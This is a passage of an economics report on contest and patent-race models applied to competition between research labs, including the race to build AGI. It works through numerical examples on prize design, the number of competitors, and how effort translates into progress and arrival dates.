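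If a third lab joins and pays 2 per unit, the prize is in effect worth 50 to it. In the auction, this lab drops out. If it did $x$ units of research, it would beat the strongest lab with a probability of only $x/60$, so its expected winnings would be at most $50x/60$, which is less than $x$. In the Tullock contest, the same lab takes part, because a first unit of research would raise its chance of winning by 1/37.5 and so bring in about 1.33. It would stay out only if the prize were worth less than 37.5 to it. Whether weak competitors drop out therefore depends on how decisive the contest is as well as on how weak they are.

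Adding another weak rival can reduce total research. If the third lab is instead an exact copy of the second, the auction has many equilibria, and by Baye and colleagues' formulas total research is between about 46.4 and 48, compared with 48 without the third lab.

Siegel (2009), in *All-Pay Contests*, extended the analysis to competitors that differ in technology, cost of capital and prior investment. He found that each competitor's expected profit is the most it could be sure of earning if its rivals never chose results that would lose them money even if they won.

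For example, suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100, and reaching progress $y$ costs $y^2$ in total. One lab has already spent 9 on earlier work, so it starts at progress 3. Its rival will never go past 10, where the cost equals the prize. The first lab could match that by spending another 91, so its expected profit is 9, the same amount it spent on its head start. Its rival's expected profit is zero.

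Many economists conclude from results like these that inequality between competitors reduces effort, which they call the discouragement effect. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the effect has no robust basis in theory, at least when everyone chooses effort once and at the same time. They show that in many models, whether inequality reduces effort depends on what the analyst holds constant when making the competitors less equal.

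For example, the prize in the table above is in effect worth 100 to one lab and 60 to the other, an average of 80. In the Tullock contest, two equal labs that valued it at 80 would do 40 units of research in total, so inequality seems to reduce research by 2.5 units. But the labs' average cost per unit is 1.33, and two equal labs with that cost would do 37.5 units, the same as the unequal pair. In the auction, the equal labs would do 80 or 75 units, compared with 48 for the unequal pair, so inequality reduces research substantially by either comparison.

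Drugov and Ryvkin also give an example in which total effort rises with inequality, because the favourite's effort increases by more than the underdog's falls. They consider the familiar story, in which both ease off, a special case. The evidence they cite from sport is mixed, as the presence of a star seems to have worsened other competitors' performance in golf and chess but improved it in sprinting and swimming.

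### A model of the race for AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, use unequal ability to predict how many teams will try to build AGI. In their model, a team that spends $x$ while its rivals spend $z$ succeeds with probability

$$p=A\,\frac{x}{b+x+z}.$$

$A$ is the best chance the team could have, given its technology. The number $b$ reflects how hard the problem is, because when $b$ is above zero, a team may fall short of that chance even without rivals. Every team may also fail.

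The teams care about winning rather than profit, and they keep spending until they would expect to make a loss. If a unit of spending costs $c$, a team breaks even when everyone's spending together reaches

$$\frac{VA}{c}-b.$$

Naudé and Dimitri call this the team's competition coefficient (they set $V$ to 1). The team with the highest coefficient raises total spending to that level. Any other team would lose money by joining, so it stays out.

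Suppose the prize is 100, with $c=1$ and $b=10$ for both teams. If $A$ is 0.5 for the first team and 0.4 for the second, their coefficients are 40 and 30. The first team spends 40 and has a 40% chance of succeeding, and the second spends nothing.

If the first team maximises profit instead, it spends less, which gives the weaker team more reason to spend. In equilibrium the first team spends 8 and the second 22, and the chance that either succeeds falls to 32%.

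Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams competing for AGI is unlikely ever to be very large. They point out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in fields such as machine learning. But their model makes the much stronger prediction that only one team competes unless the top coefficients are exactly equal. Several labs are now racing at the frontier, so they would have to be almost perfectly matched or have an aim other than the one the model assumes. The prediction of a single competitor probably depends mostly on that assumed aim. If both teams in the example maximised profit instead, both would compete, spending about 12.1 and 7.6.

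They also add a second prize for an advanced system that falls short of AGI. If this prize is worth 20 and the first team's chance of winning it is at most 0.5, the team's spending rises from 40 to 50. The team also becomes slightly more likely to build AGI, which Naudé and Dimitri think would make public control more urgent.

This prize increases effort because it is additional money and a team has to invest to have a chance of winning it. The earlier point that a valuable second place reduces effort applies to a payment that the loser receives however much it spent, since that payment narrows the gap between winning and losing.

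### When sharper competition reduces progress

Competition can discourage identical competitors too. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) show that in contests with convex costs, contestants exert less effort when prizes become more unequal, new contestants join or the contest grows in scale. Their "effort" is what this report calls progress, since it is the quantity whose marginal cost rises.

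Suppose three identical labs compete in an all-pay auction for prizes worth 100 in total, and progress is the square root of spending. If the winner takes everything, each lab makes an average progress of 5. If the top two labs receive 50 each, the average is about 5.55. Each lab spends 33.3 on average in both cases, because identical labs compete away their whole expected profit. With a single prize, a lab's spending ranges from almost nothing to nearly 100, while with two prizes it never exceeds 50. Because returns diminish, the same average spending produces more progress when it varies less.

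New entrants have a similar effect. With a single prize of 100, each lab's average progress is 6.67 with two labs, 5 with three and 4 with four. Scale matters too. If two separate races, each with two labs and a prize of 100, merge into one race with four labs and two such prizes, average progress falls from 6.67 to about 6.39. Fang and colleagues conclude that companies can get more out of employees by holding promotion contests within divisions than by holding one across the whole firm.

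The theorem requires that contestants be identical, know each other's costs, and be ranked exactly by effort. It also depends on the shape of costs, since more unequal prizes have no effect on effort when costs are linear and raise it when costs are concave. *Choosing your own luck* also notes that the theorem concerns contests without risk taking, whereas a real lab can gamble on a long shot.

*The effect of competition in contests* drops the assumption that competitors know each other's costs. More unequal prizes then tend to discourage high-cost competitors and encourage low-cost ones, and the overall effect depends on how common each type is. When competitors differ only in the price they pay for inputs such as compute, a winner-take-all prize leads them to use the most inputs, but it may not produce the most progress if returns diminish.

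In *Optimal Contest Design*, Letina, Liu and Netzer study which rules a contest organiser should choose. They find conditions under which the best contest has prizes that are as equal as possible and an intermediate level of decisiveness. If the organiser can observe effort fairly accurately, an all-pay auction with a cap on effort is as good as any other design. The AI race has no such organiser, and the labs are neither identical nor well informed about each other, so the theorem is better read as a warning that sharper rivalry may add little progress than as a forecast that progress will fall.

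### Two common errors

An analyst cannot tell from $r$ alone how quickly returns diminish. Suppose two labs each spend 25 on a prize of 100, and the analyst correctly infers that $r=1$. That value is consistent with constant returns ($a=1$, $m=1$), square-root returns ($a=0.5$, $m=2$) and returns that diminish much faster ($a=0.25$, $m=4$). If the prize doubles, spending doubles in every case, but progress rises by 100%, 41% and 19% respectively.

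A jump in spending can make a race look more productive than it is. Competitors may be spending more because research has become easier to scale up, or only because customers have become quicker to switch to the leader. To tell these apart, the analyst needs separate evidence on how much progress extra spending buys and how much a lead is worth.

More rivals do not necessarily make each competitor try harder. The table gives average spending for a prize of 100, with $r=1$ in the Tullock contest.

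| Number of labs | Each lab, Tullock contest | Total, Tullock contest | Each lab, all-pay auction | Total, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 100 |

A lab alone in a Tullock contest could win with a token amount, so the first rival makes it spend much more. Every later rival makes each lab spend less, because the lab's chance of winning, $p$, falls further below one half and $p(1-p)$ shrinks. As these later rivals join, total spending rises in the Tullock contest and stays the same in the auction.

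But an extra rival can make each competitor try harder in Gan's model and, when searching is cheap, in Ozdenoren and Erkurt's correction of Taylor's tournament.

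## Choosing whether the best result or the total counts

In a Tullock contest, going from two labs to ten raises total spending but lowers what each lab spends. Whether that speeds up the technology depends on how the labs' results combine. Ten modest results may be worth more than two good ones if results add up, but less if only the best one counts.

### Rewarding the best result and valuing it

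The claim that the prize in a race goes to the best performer is easily confused with the claim that the public, or a sponsor paying for the research, benefits only from the best performance. Either can be true without the other.

In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, a study of how an organiser should divide its prize money, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) note that sponsors offered over 50 major aviation prizes between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1929 to stimulate a young industry. The prizes went to winners, but a losing aircraft also served that purpose if it taught engineers something. The opposite case would be a government that gives ten labs equal grants to develop a vaccine and then uses only the best vaccine.

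When the contest is for knowledge, often only the best result counts, because a second copy of the same discovery adds little. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models people searching for one object, such as a patentable invention or a software flaw. The object is worth the same to the sponsor whether one searcher finds it or twenty do.

But the losers' work can be valuable as well:

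- Findings may be complementary. If one lab discovers a better battery material and another a cheaper way to manufacture it, a good battery needs both.
- Several products may be useful. A vaccine that survives without refrigeration is worth having even if another vaccine protects slightly better.
- Repeating a result makes it more reliable. Suppose that 80% of findings of some kind are true, and that a second lab would confirm a true one four times in five and a false one only once in twenty. If the second lab confirms the finding, the chance that it is true rises to 98.5%.

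Different questions about the same industry can also call for different measures. The date when an AI capability first exists depends on the leading lab, but the price customers pay for it depends on how many labs can offer it.

### Best shot, summation and weakest link

In a 1983 article on public goods, Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual contributions can combine. Under summation, the outcome is the total of what everyone contributes. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when several missile batteries fire at one incoming warhead and a single hit is enough. In the weakest-link case, only the smallest counts. His example was a low-lying island where each resident builds part of the sea wall, and the lowest part decides whether the island floods. For two labs with progress $y_1$ and $y_2$, the three outcomes are

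$$y_1+y_2,\qquad \max(y_1,y_2),\qquad \min(y_1,y_2).$$

In the earlier example of two industries with equal total effort, the labs that put in 9 and 1 had a better best result than the labs that put in 5 each, but their results added up to less and their worst result was lower.

The date of a breakthrough is a best-shot outcome. A machine built from parts that different firms develop may be closer to a weakest-link outcome, since one poor part can limit how well the whole machine works. Safety can also be a weakest-link outcome if one careless lab can cause a disaster that affects everyone.

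When only the best result counts (a best-shot outcome), the prize gives every lab a reason to work, but the public uses only one lab's work. More rivalry can then increase waste if labs duplicate each other's research.

### One race, two measures

Suppose identical labs compete for a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest, with $r=0.5$ and progress equal to the square root of spending. The equilibrium formula from the previous section gives these results.

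| Number of labs | Spending by each lab | Total spending | Total progress | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 37.5 | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 45.0 | 21.2 | 2.1 |

Going from two labs to ten triples total progress but lowers the best result by 40%. An analyst would therefore conclude that competition greatly speeds up the technology if they measured total progress, but that it slows the technology down if they measured the best result.

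Most of the rise in total progress comes from spreading the money across ten labs. Total spending rises by only 80%, but each lab stays on the early part of its curve, where a little money buys a lot of progress. The technology reaches 21.2 if the labs' early steps are all different, but only 2.1 if all ten labs solve the same easy problems.

A single lab spending the whole 45 would reach 6.7, but a lab with no rivals would spend only a token amount. In this example, the best result is highest with two labs.

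These figures don't account for luck in research. If each lab's result depends partly on chance, ten labs are more likely than two to produce an exceptional result, which can reverse the ranking.

### The highest effort in an all-pay auction

In the all-pay auction, identical labs randomise their spending, so the highest effort is uncertain even though the labs are equal. Each lab spends $x$ or less with probability $(x/V)^{1/(n-1)}$. All $n$ of them do so with that probability multiplied by itself $n$ times, which is $(x/V)^{n/(n-1)}$. The highest effort exceeds $x$ the rest of the time, and adding up these chances over all values of $x$ gives its average:

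$$\int_0^V\left[1-\left(\frac{x}{V}\right)^{n/(n-1)}\right]dx=\frac{nV}{2n-1}.$$

With two labs, the highest effort averages two thirds of the prize. As more labs join, that average falls toward one half, while total effort still averages the whole prize. The highest effort stays above half the prize on average because, in a large field, most labs spend almost nothing and a few spend a great deal.

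If the prize is 100 and progress is the square root of spending, the best result averages 8.0 with two labs, 7.3 with four and 6.9 with ten. Total progress averages 13.3, 16.0 and 18.2. As in the Tullock contest, adding labs lowers the best result and raises the total, but here the best result falls less.

With two labs, the auction's best result of 8.0 is also higher than the 7.07 that both labs reach in a Tullock contest with $r=2$, although average spending is the same.

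### When competitors differ in skill

An extra lab can raise the best result if it might be better than the others. In *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) study all-pay auctions in which the sponsor benefits only from the best submission. Each competitor privately knows its skill, and the quality of its work is its skill times its effort.

In one of their examples, every skill level between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The table compares this example with a field in which every lab has a skill of 1 and knows that the others do too. The prize is 100, and returns to effort are constant.

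| Number of labs | Total, identical labs | Best, identical labs | Total, varied skills | Best, varied skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 52.6 | 81.8 | 45.0 |

Adding a lab to a contest between identical labs only lowers each one's chance of winning. When labs differ in skill, a larger field is more likely to include a very able lab, which also has to work harder because it is more likely to face another strong one. An analyst adding a fourth lab therefore has to decide whether to give it the same skill as the first three or draw its skill anew from the range of possible skills.

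Chawla and colleagues also prove that the best submission is worth, on average, at least half of all submissions combined, which limits how much a sponsor loses by not being able to use the losers' work. Competitors that are unlikely to win don't do much work, so most of the work comes from those near the top. If the sponsor instead auctioned a contract and only the winner worked, it would get the same total value in a single submission, so the contest gives it at least half the quality it would get from that auction. Compared with the best possible auction, the loss can be larger for some distributions of skill, but the contest still delivers at least a quarter as much.

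The best result is guaranteed to be at least half of the total only if the highest result is certain to win. In the Tullock contest with ten equal labs, the best result was only a tenth of the total. The guarantee also requires constant returns. In the auction between identical labs with square-root returns, the best result's share of total progress falls toward one third as the number of labs grows.

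### When more searchers find less

Inviting more people to search for an object can even lower the chance that anyone finds it. Gersbach and colleagues get this result in a model where each person decides whether to search, at a cost that only that person knows.

A simplified version, in which everyone has the same cost, shows why. Suppose that searching costs 60, anyone who searches will find the object, and one finder, drawn at random, gets a prize of 100. A person invited alone will certainly search. If the sponsor invites two people and both search, each can expect only 50, so both lose money on average. If they can't agree on who should stay out, in the symmetric equilibrium each searches 80% of the time, and 4% of the time neither searches and the object is missed. With three people, each searches about 48% of the time and they miss the object about 14% of the time. As the number of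 people grows, the chance of missing it approaches 32%.

The effect would be weaker or absent if the extra people included some with much lower costs. But Gersbach and colleagues show that even an unlimited crowd can't guarantee success unless some people can search at no cost or enjoy searching.

### One prize or several

As before, effort with a convex cost in these models corresponds to progress with diminishing returns, and a linear cost means constant returns.

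Moldovanu and Sela look for the division of prize money that produces the highest total effort. The competitors in their model differ in ability, and each knows only its own. A single prize is best when the cost of effort is linear or concave, but several prizes may be best when it is convex.

A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the most able. A second prize encourages competitors of middling ability, who have a realistic chance of winning it, but makes the most able work less because coming second is less bad. Under diminishing returns, middling competitors can make more progress with little extra effort, while each further step already takes the leaders a lot of effort. The gain in the middle can therefore exceed the loss at the top, but a sponsor that values only the best result is still worse off.

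The earlier example of three identical labs competing for 100 in an all-pay auction, with square-root returns, makes the conflict clear.

| Prizes | Average total spending | Average total progress | Average best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of 100 | 100 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Two prizes of 50 | 100 | 16.7 | 6.7 |

Sharing the prize raises total progress by 11%, for the reason given in the previous section, but lowers the best result by about the same percentage.

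Other assumptions about costs and luck change the answer for the total. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* finds that prizes for nearly all contestants are best if costs are convex and the marginal cost of the first unit of effort is close to zero. Square-root returns meet that condition, because the first small step of progress takes almost no effort. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) finds that a single prize gives the highest total when extreme luck is rare, while splitting the prize is better when extreme luck is common, as in sales of creative and innovative products. In *Choosing your own luck*, competitors choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work, and a single prize then gives the highest expected effort for many cost functions, including convex ones.

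Chawla and colleagues prove that, when only the best result counts, a single prize beats any other division fixed in advance, assuming constant returns and skills known only to each competitor. They compare this with TopCoder, a programming site that gave two thirds of the money to the best entry and one third to the runner-up. By their result, giving everything to the winner would have produced a better winning entry. But the proof also assumes that the number of competitors is fixed, that they all take part, and that taking part requires nothing beyond the work itself.

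### Setting a minimum standard or adding a final

A sponsor can also refuse to pay for poor work. In the example with two competitors and varied skills, Chawla and colleagues' formulas give these averages for a prize of 100.

| Minimum standard | Average total | Average best result | Chance that nobody meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 25.0 | 0% |
| 25 | 41.7 | 32.8 | 25% |
| 33.3 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 33% |

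A standard of 25 gives the highest total, and a slightly stricter one gives the best winning entry. The difference between them is small compared with the gain from having a standard at all. But a sponsor that urgently needs something usable might reject both, because either could leave it with nothing.

Adding a final can also raise the best result without raising the total. According to Chawla and colleagues, Moldovanu and Sela showed in a 2006 paper that one large contest gives the highest total among the formats they compared, but that with enough competitors, splitting them into two divisions and holding a final between the winners gives a higher best result.

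Chawla and colleagues find that favouring one of two equally promising competitors can improve the best result. The favoured competitor is guaranteed to win if it reaches a high standard, which gives it a reason to do so. In their example, this lowers the total and raises the best result only from 0.396 to 0.397, which hardly justifies an unfair contest.

### Who should be allowed to compete

Most of these results assume that everyone competes. In *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, Ghosh and McAfee (2018) study identical contestants who must pay to enter and can stay out. In their model, subsidising entry may increase total quality but doesn't improve the best submission. Charging an entry fee and giving the money to the winner can improve the best submission.

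For example, suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100, entering costs 10 and each unit of progress costs 1. Without a fee, each lab enters 90% of the time, total progress averages 81 and the best result averages 56.7. If each entrant also pays a fee of 20 and the winner collects the fees, each lab enters 75% of the time. Total progress falls to 78.8, but the best result rises to 59.1 because the labs compete for a larger prize when both enter.

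The opposite policy, offering several prizes, makes sense if prizes affect who takes part but not how hard they work. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, model contestants who always do their best once they enter. If entry costs everyone the same, several equal prizes are best even for a sponsor that wants only the top entry, because they attract the most entrants. If entry costs differ, the top entry in a single-prize contest is still worth at least a third of the best achievable. Sponsors seeking the highest quality may also offer several prizes when they compete for entrants, according to a 2020 finding by Stouras and colleagues cited in *From Monopoly to Competition*.

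In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) let the organiser, who can see everyone's ability, admit only the ablest contestants. They conclude that a contest between the two ablest, with a single prize, produces the highest individual effort whatever the cost function. To maximise total effort when costs are linear, they recommend a longer shortlist, of up to about 32% of a large field, with equal prizes for everyone on it except whoever finishes last.

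The result for two contestants holds in a small example with three competitors whose skills are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three compete for a prize of 100, the best result averages 33.3. If the organiser keeps only the two ablest, the average rises to 42.5, according to the paper's formula. Keeping two at random would lower it to 25, so the benefit depends on selecting by skill.

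With more contestants, the same formula gives impossible answers. For ten registered contestants and linear costs, it implies that a contestant of the highest ability spends about 166 to win a prize of 100. That contestant would do better to spend nothing, so this can't be an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues also calculate that total effort grows in proportion to the number registered, but it can't keep growing when ability is limited and the prize money is fixed. Their general conclusions are therefore unreliable as they stand.

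The case for a small field is stronger when the labs are known to be identical, because the highest effort in the all-pay auction is then greatest with two labs. But nobody selects the entrants in a technological race. A government that limited the number of AI labs would have to guess which were most capable, and a bad guess could do more harm than the extra rivalry did good.

### Effort spent on the score

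In the models so far, a higher result always means better work. In practice, a sponsor often rewards a score, which competitors can raise in ways the sponsor doesn't value. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models this problem in machine-learning competitions.

Each competitor divides its time between two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as designing a new algorithm, is more productive for competitors with more expertise. Mechanistic effort, such as trying many settings of a standard program, works equally well for everyone and becomes more productive as AI tools improve. Both raise the score, but the sponsor wants only the creative kind and can't observe how competitors divide their time.

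Suppose the first hour of trying settings adds 2 points and each later hour adds 0.1 points less than the one before. An hour of creative work adds 1.5 points for an expert and 0.5 for a novice. If each has only five hours, both spend all five on settings. If competition makes them work fifteen hours, the expert spends the other ten on creative work, while the novice spends all fifteen on settings. The expert scores 24 and the novice 19.5, although the sponsor wanted creative work and the novice did none.

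Qiu and colleagues define performance manipulation as a shift, caused by competition, toward mechanistic effort with no increase in creative effort. In their model, the least able competitors do this but the most able don't. If AI tools become productive enough, even the most able abandon creative work, and scores no longer show who has expertise.

The paper tests parts of the model on 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 programs that contestants had published. More able contestants used more creative techniques than less able ones, but about the same number of mechanistic techniques. The paper describes the gap in creative techniques as roughly twofold in one place and roughly 50% in another.

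This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of effort differ, but it doesn't show that competition causes manipulation. That would require comparing contestants with similar people working outside a contest. Only about 3% of entries had public code, and contestants who share their code may be unusual. Kaggle's measure of ability also depends partly on how popular a contestant's shared code is. The contests ended before ChatGPT appeared, so they don't show what happens when AI tools are powerful.

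Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper prizes, which in their model lead fewer competitors to manipulate their scores. They call one set of prizes steeper than another only if every step up in rank brings at least as large an increase in reward. Replacing two prizes of 50 with one of 100 doesn't qualify when three labs compete, because moving from third place to second would then bring nothing instead of 50. If last place already pays nothing, the organiser can't make the prizes steeper in this sense without spending more money, so the result doesn't support giving a fixed sum to a single winner.

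Qiu and colleagues give the race to build large language models as one example of a machine-learning contest. If labs in that race work to raise test scores in ways that don't make their models more useful, an analyst who measures progress by the highest score will overestimate how fast the best models are improving. Adding up the labs' scores would repeat the error for every lab.

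## Turning effort into an arrival date

To predict when a technology will arrive, an analyst needs a rule that converts effort into speed of progress. Under the same diminishing returns, extra labs can speed a race up or slow it down, depending on how much of that progress comes from luck.

### Splitting a budget

Suppose a project pays a one-time budget of $x$ at the start and then covers $0.05\sqrt{x}$ of the distance to a new technology each year. With a budget of 100, it covers half the distance a year and finishes in 2 years. If four labs have 25 each and share nothing, they all repeat the same work, each covering a quarter of the distance a year and finishing after 4 years.

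Now suppose that the technology needs a single breakthrough and that $0.05\sqrt{x}$ is the hazard rate, the chance per year, at any given moment, that the breakthrough comes if it hasn't already. A lab with a constant hazard rate $h$ waits $1/h$ years on average, so a project with a budget of 100 still takes 2 years on average. Each of the four smaller labs has a hazard rate of 0.25 and would take an average of 4 years alone. If their breakthroughs arrive independently, their hazard rates add up to 1, and the first breakthrough comes after 1 year on average.

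Splitting the budget among $n$ labs multiplies the arrival time by $\sqrt n$ when progress is certain and divides it by $\sqrt n$ when hazard rates add.

Most projects probably fall between these cases. Suppose the technology takes several breakthroughs in a row, and each lab has to make all of them itself. In the table, a small lab's average total time stays at 4 years, divided equally between the stages.

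| Stages in the project | One project with 100 | First of four labs with 25 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 years | 1.00 years |
| 2 | 2.00 years | 1.61 years |
| 3 | 2.00 years | 1.95 years |
| 4 | 2.00 years | 2.18 years |
| Certain progress | 2.00 years | 4.00 years |

With more stages, good luck at one tends to cancel bad luck at another. The labs then finish closer together, and the luckiest lab gains less. Splitting the budget barely helps with three stages and causes a delay with four.

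Scaling up a known method is probably closer to the bottom row, and searching for a new one is probably closer to the top row. Gan treats AI progress as certain. When labs in that model halve the share of compute they give to research, the race lengthens from 18 months to only 22.1 months, because their compute keeps growing.

A single company can get the same gain by splitting its budget among teams. If it ran four independent teams with 25 each, it would also get its breakthrough after a year on average. This helps explain why Sah and Stiglitz, whose model lets each firm run several projects, found that the number of firms doesn't matter. An extra company brings the date forward only if it adds money or tries something the others would not have tried.

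### Paying up front or paying until someone wins

In a real race the labs choose their own budgets. Loury assumes that each lab pays $x_i$ at the start, which gives it a hazard rate of $h(x_i)$, and that the first to succeed gets the prize $V$. Write $\Sigma h$ for the sum of all the hazard rates. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time $t$ is $e^{-t\Sigma h}$. In the next instant, $dt$, lab $i$ wins with probability $h(x_i)\,dt$, and a prize at time $t$ is worth $Ve^{-\rho t}$ today, where $\rho$ is the discount rate. Adding up over all dates gives the lab's expected payoff:

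$$\int_0^\infty V\,h(x_i)\,e^{-(\rho+\Sigma h)t}\,dt-x_i=\frac{V\,h(x_i)}{\rho+\Sigma h}-x_i.$$

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how the labs pay. In their model a lab spends $x_i$ per year, and it stops paying as soon as anyone succeeds. Its expected cost in today's money is therefore $x_i/(\rho+\Sigma h)$. Leaving out a fixed start-up cost that they also allow, the payoff is

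$$\frac{V\,h(x_i)-x_i}{\rho+\Sigma h}.$$

The table shows the equilibrium in each model when the prize is 400, the discount rate is 10% a year and $h(x)=0.05\sqrt{x}$.

| Number of labs | Loury: each lab's spending | Loury: average years to discovery | Lee and Wilde: each lab's spending per year | Lee and Wilde: average years to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2 | 3.28 | 21.5 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 1.43 | 51.7 | 1.39 |
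| 4 | 35.5 | 0.84 | 75.0 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 0.48 | 90.0 | 0.21 |

From two labs onward, more rivals lower each lab's effort in Loury's model and raise it in Lee and Wilde's.

In Loury's model, let $a$ be the combined hazard rate of a lab's rivals. The lab stops spending when one more unit brings in only as much as it costs:

$$V\,h'(x)\,\frac{a+\rho}{(a+\rho+h)^2}=1.$$

Here $h'(x)$ is the increase in the hazard rate from one more unit of spending. For a given $h$, the fraction is largest when $a+\rho$ equals $h$. As in Tullock's contest, extra effort helps most when the lab has an even chance of winning. With two or more identical labs, the rivals' combined hazard rate is already at least as high as the lab's own, so another rival makes the fraction smaller and the lab spends less. But a lab with no rivals may spend more when the first one appears, as in the table.

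In Lee and Wilde's model, the condition simplifies to

$$h'(x)\,(V-W)=1,$$

where $W$ is the lab's expected payoff from staying in the race. A breakthrough today wins $V$ but also ends the race, so the lab gives up $W$. With one rival, $W$ is about 112, so an immediate win is worth 288 more than carrying on. With three rivals, $W$ is only 54 and the gain rises to 346. More rivals therefore make each lab work harder, because waiting is worth less. They also shorten the time for which the lab has to pay.

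The two models disagree less than they seem to, because spending is a total in one and a yearly rate in the other. Multiplying yearly spending in Lee and Wilde's model by the average length of the race gives a total per lab of 72 with two labs, 43 with four and 19 with ten. Each lab's total spending therefore falls in both models as the number of labs grows. Two analysts studying the same industry could draw opposite conclusions if one compared annual research budgets and the other compared the full cost of projects.

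*The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* cites evidence that competition leads individual firms to invest more in innovation. This evidence fits Lee and Wilde's model better, at least if it comes from annual budgets.

The choice between the models should depend on the contracts labs sign. A data centre that a lab must pay for whoever wins is closer to Loury's cost, while salaries and electricity that it can cut are closer to Lee and Wilde's. Many labs have both kinds of cost, so a new rival could raise or lower their effort.

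In both models, discovery comes sooner when there are more labs. In Lee and Wilde's, each lab also works harder. In Loury's, the existing labs cut back when another enters, but by less than the newcomer adds, provided that the equilibrium is stable. Loury's stability condition is roughly that when one lab does slightly more research, the others respond with only a small cut. Diminishing returns help because a lab's hazard rate falls proportionally less than its budget. Going from two labs to ten cuts each lab's budget by 65% but its hazard rate by only 41%, so the total hazard rate rises from 0.70 to 2.08.

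Fudenberg and Koh describe both as models with a single investment choice. A lab's hazard rate also doesn't depend on how long it has been working, so no lab is ever ahead.

### When too many labs enter

An earlier discovery may not be worth the extra spending. Loury found that, for a given number of labs, each one spends more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores the harm its success does to its rivals' chances. In the example, four labs spend 35.5 each, but their joint payoff would be highest if they spent 6.8 each. The average time to discovery would then rise from 0.84 to 1.92 years.

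Loury also found that too many labs enter. If returns diminish from the first unit, even a small programme is profitable on average, so labs keep entering without limit unless entry costs something. Suppose opening a lab costs 20 in the example. Ten labs enter, because an eleventh would lose money. The other nine bring discovery forward by 2.8 years, but the ten together spend nearly all of the prize and keep only 9 after all costs, while a single lab would have kept 244.

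These conclusions assume that the technology is worth no more to society than to the winner. If it's worth 4,000 to society, ten times the prize, the best number of labs is five or six. Ten labs are still too many, but the extra ones reduce society's net benefit by only about 1%. An analyst therefore can't call entry excessive without estimating how much of the technology's value the winner captures.

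If returns rise at first, as Loury allows, a limited number of labs enter, until none expects a profit. Each runs a programme too small to get the most out of its money. Lee and Wilde found that this result about size depends on how labs pay. In their model, which has a fixed start-up cost, labs end up larger than the most efficient scale. Loury's conclusions about excessive spending and entry still hold.

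### The best of many draws

Some races reward the best result rather than the earliest. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) studies research tournaments of this kind, which suit a sponsor who can't observe how hard researchers work or prove in court how good their results are. Taylor concludes that the sponsor should limit entry because each contestant's effort falls as more join, though Ozdenoren and Erkurt's correction means that this isn't always so.

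Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, use a version with a simple solution. Each unit of effort buys one random draw, an attempt whose quality depends only on luck, and all draws come from the same distribution. If one lab makes 10 draws and two others make 5 each, every one of the 20 draws is equally likely to be the highest. The first lab therefore wins half the time. In general,

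$$p_i=\frac{x_i}{x_1+\dots+x_n},$$

which is Tullock's rule with $r=1$.

The expected best result depends only on the total number of draws. If a single draw falls below some quality $q$ with probability $F(q)$, all $Z$ draws fall below it with probability $F(q)^Z$, no matter who makes them. So in this model, ranking races by the total measure always gives the same order as ranking them by the best-result measure.

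Suppose each draw costs 1 and the prize is 100. Two labs then make 50 draws in total, and ten labs make 90. In the previous section, going from two labs to ten lowered the best result by 40%. Here it raises the best result by about 13% if the draws follow an exponential distribution, in which higher results are steadily rarer. The rise is small because most of the extra draws fall short of the best result already found.

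Fullerton and McAfee are mainly concerned with how to select contestants. When contestants have different costs and entry is expensive, a sponsor who already has the most able contestants gains little from adding another, because the newcomer adds a fixed cost and pays more for each draw. An ordinary auction for places in the contest generally doesn't select the most able researchers, but an all-pay auction does.

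### When rent-seeking, innovation and patent races are the same game

Baye and Hoppe showed that results about one of these games can carry over to the others. Fullerton and McAfee's tournament is already the same as Tullock's rent-seeking contest. Loury's patent race becomes a Tullock contest if we rewrite the payoff as

$$\frac{h(x_i)}{\Sigma h}\times\frac{\Sigma h}{\rho+\Sigma h}\,V-x_i.$$

The lab's share of the total hazard rate is its chance of winning, and the second fraction reduces the prize's value because the prize arrives later. If labs don't discount the future ($\rho=0$) and the hazard rate is proportional to $x^r$, this is exactly Tullock's contest. A positive $\rho$ acts like an extra competitor with fixed effort whose winnings nobody receives. The number $b$ in Naudé and Dimitri's model of the race for AGI plays the same role. With two labs in the example, discounting removes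 about 12% of the prize's value.

Lee and Wilde's race doesn't fit this form because a lab's cost depends on its rivals' effort as well as its own. When a rival works harder, every lab pays for less time.

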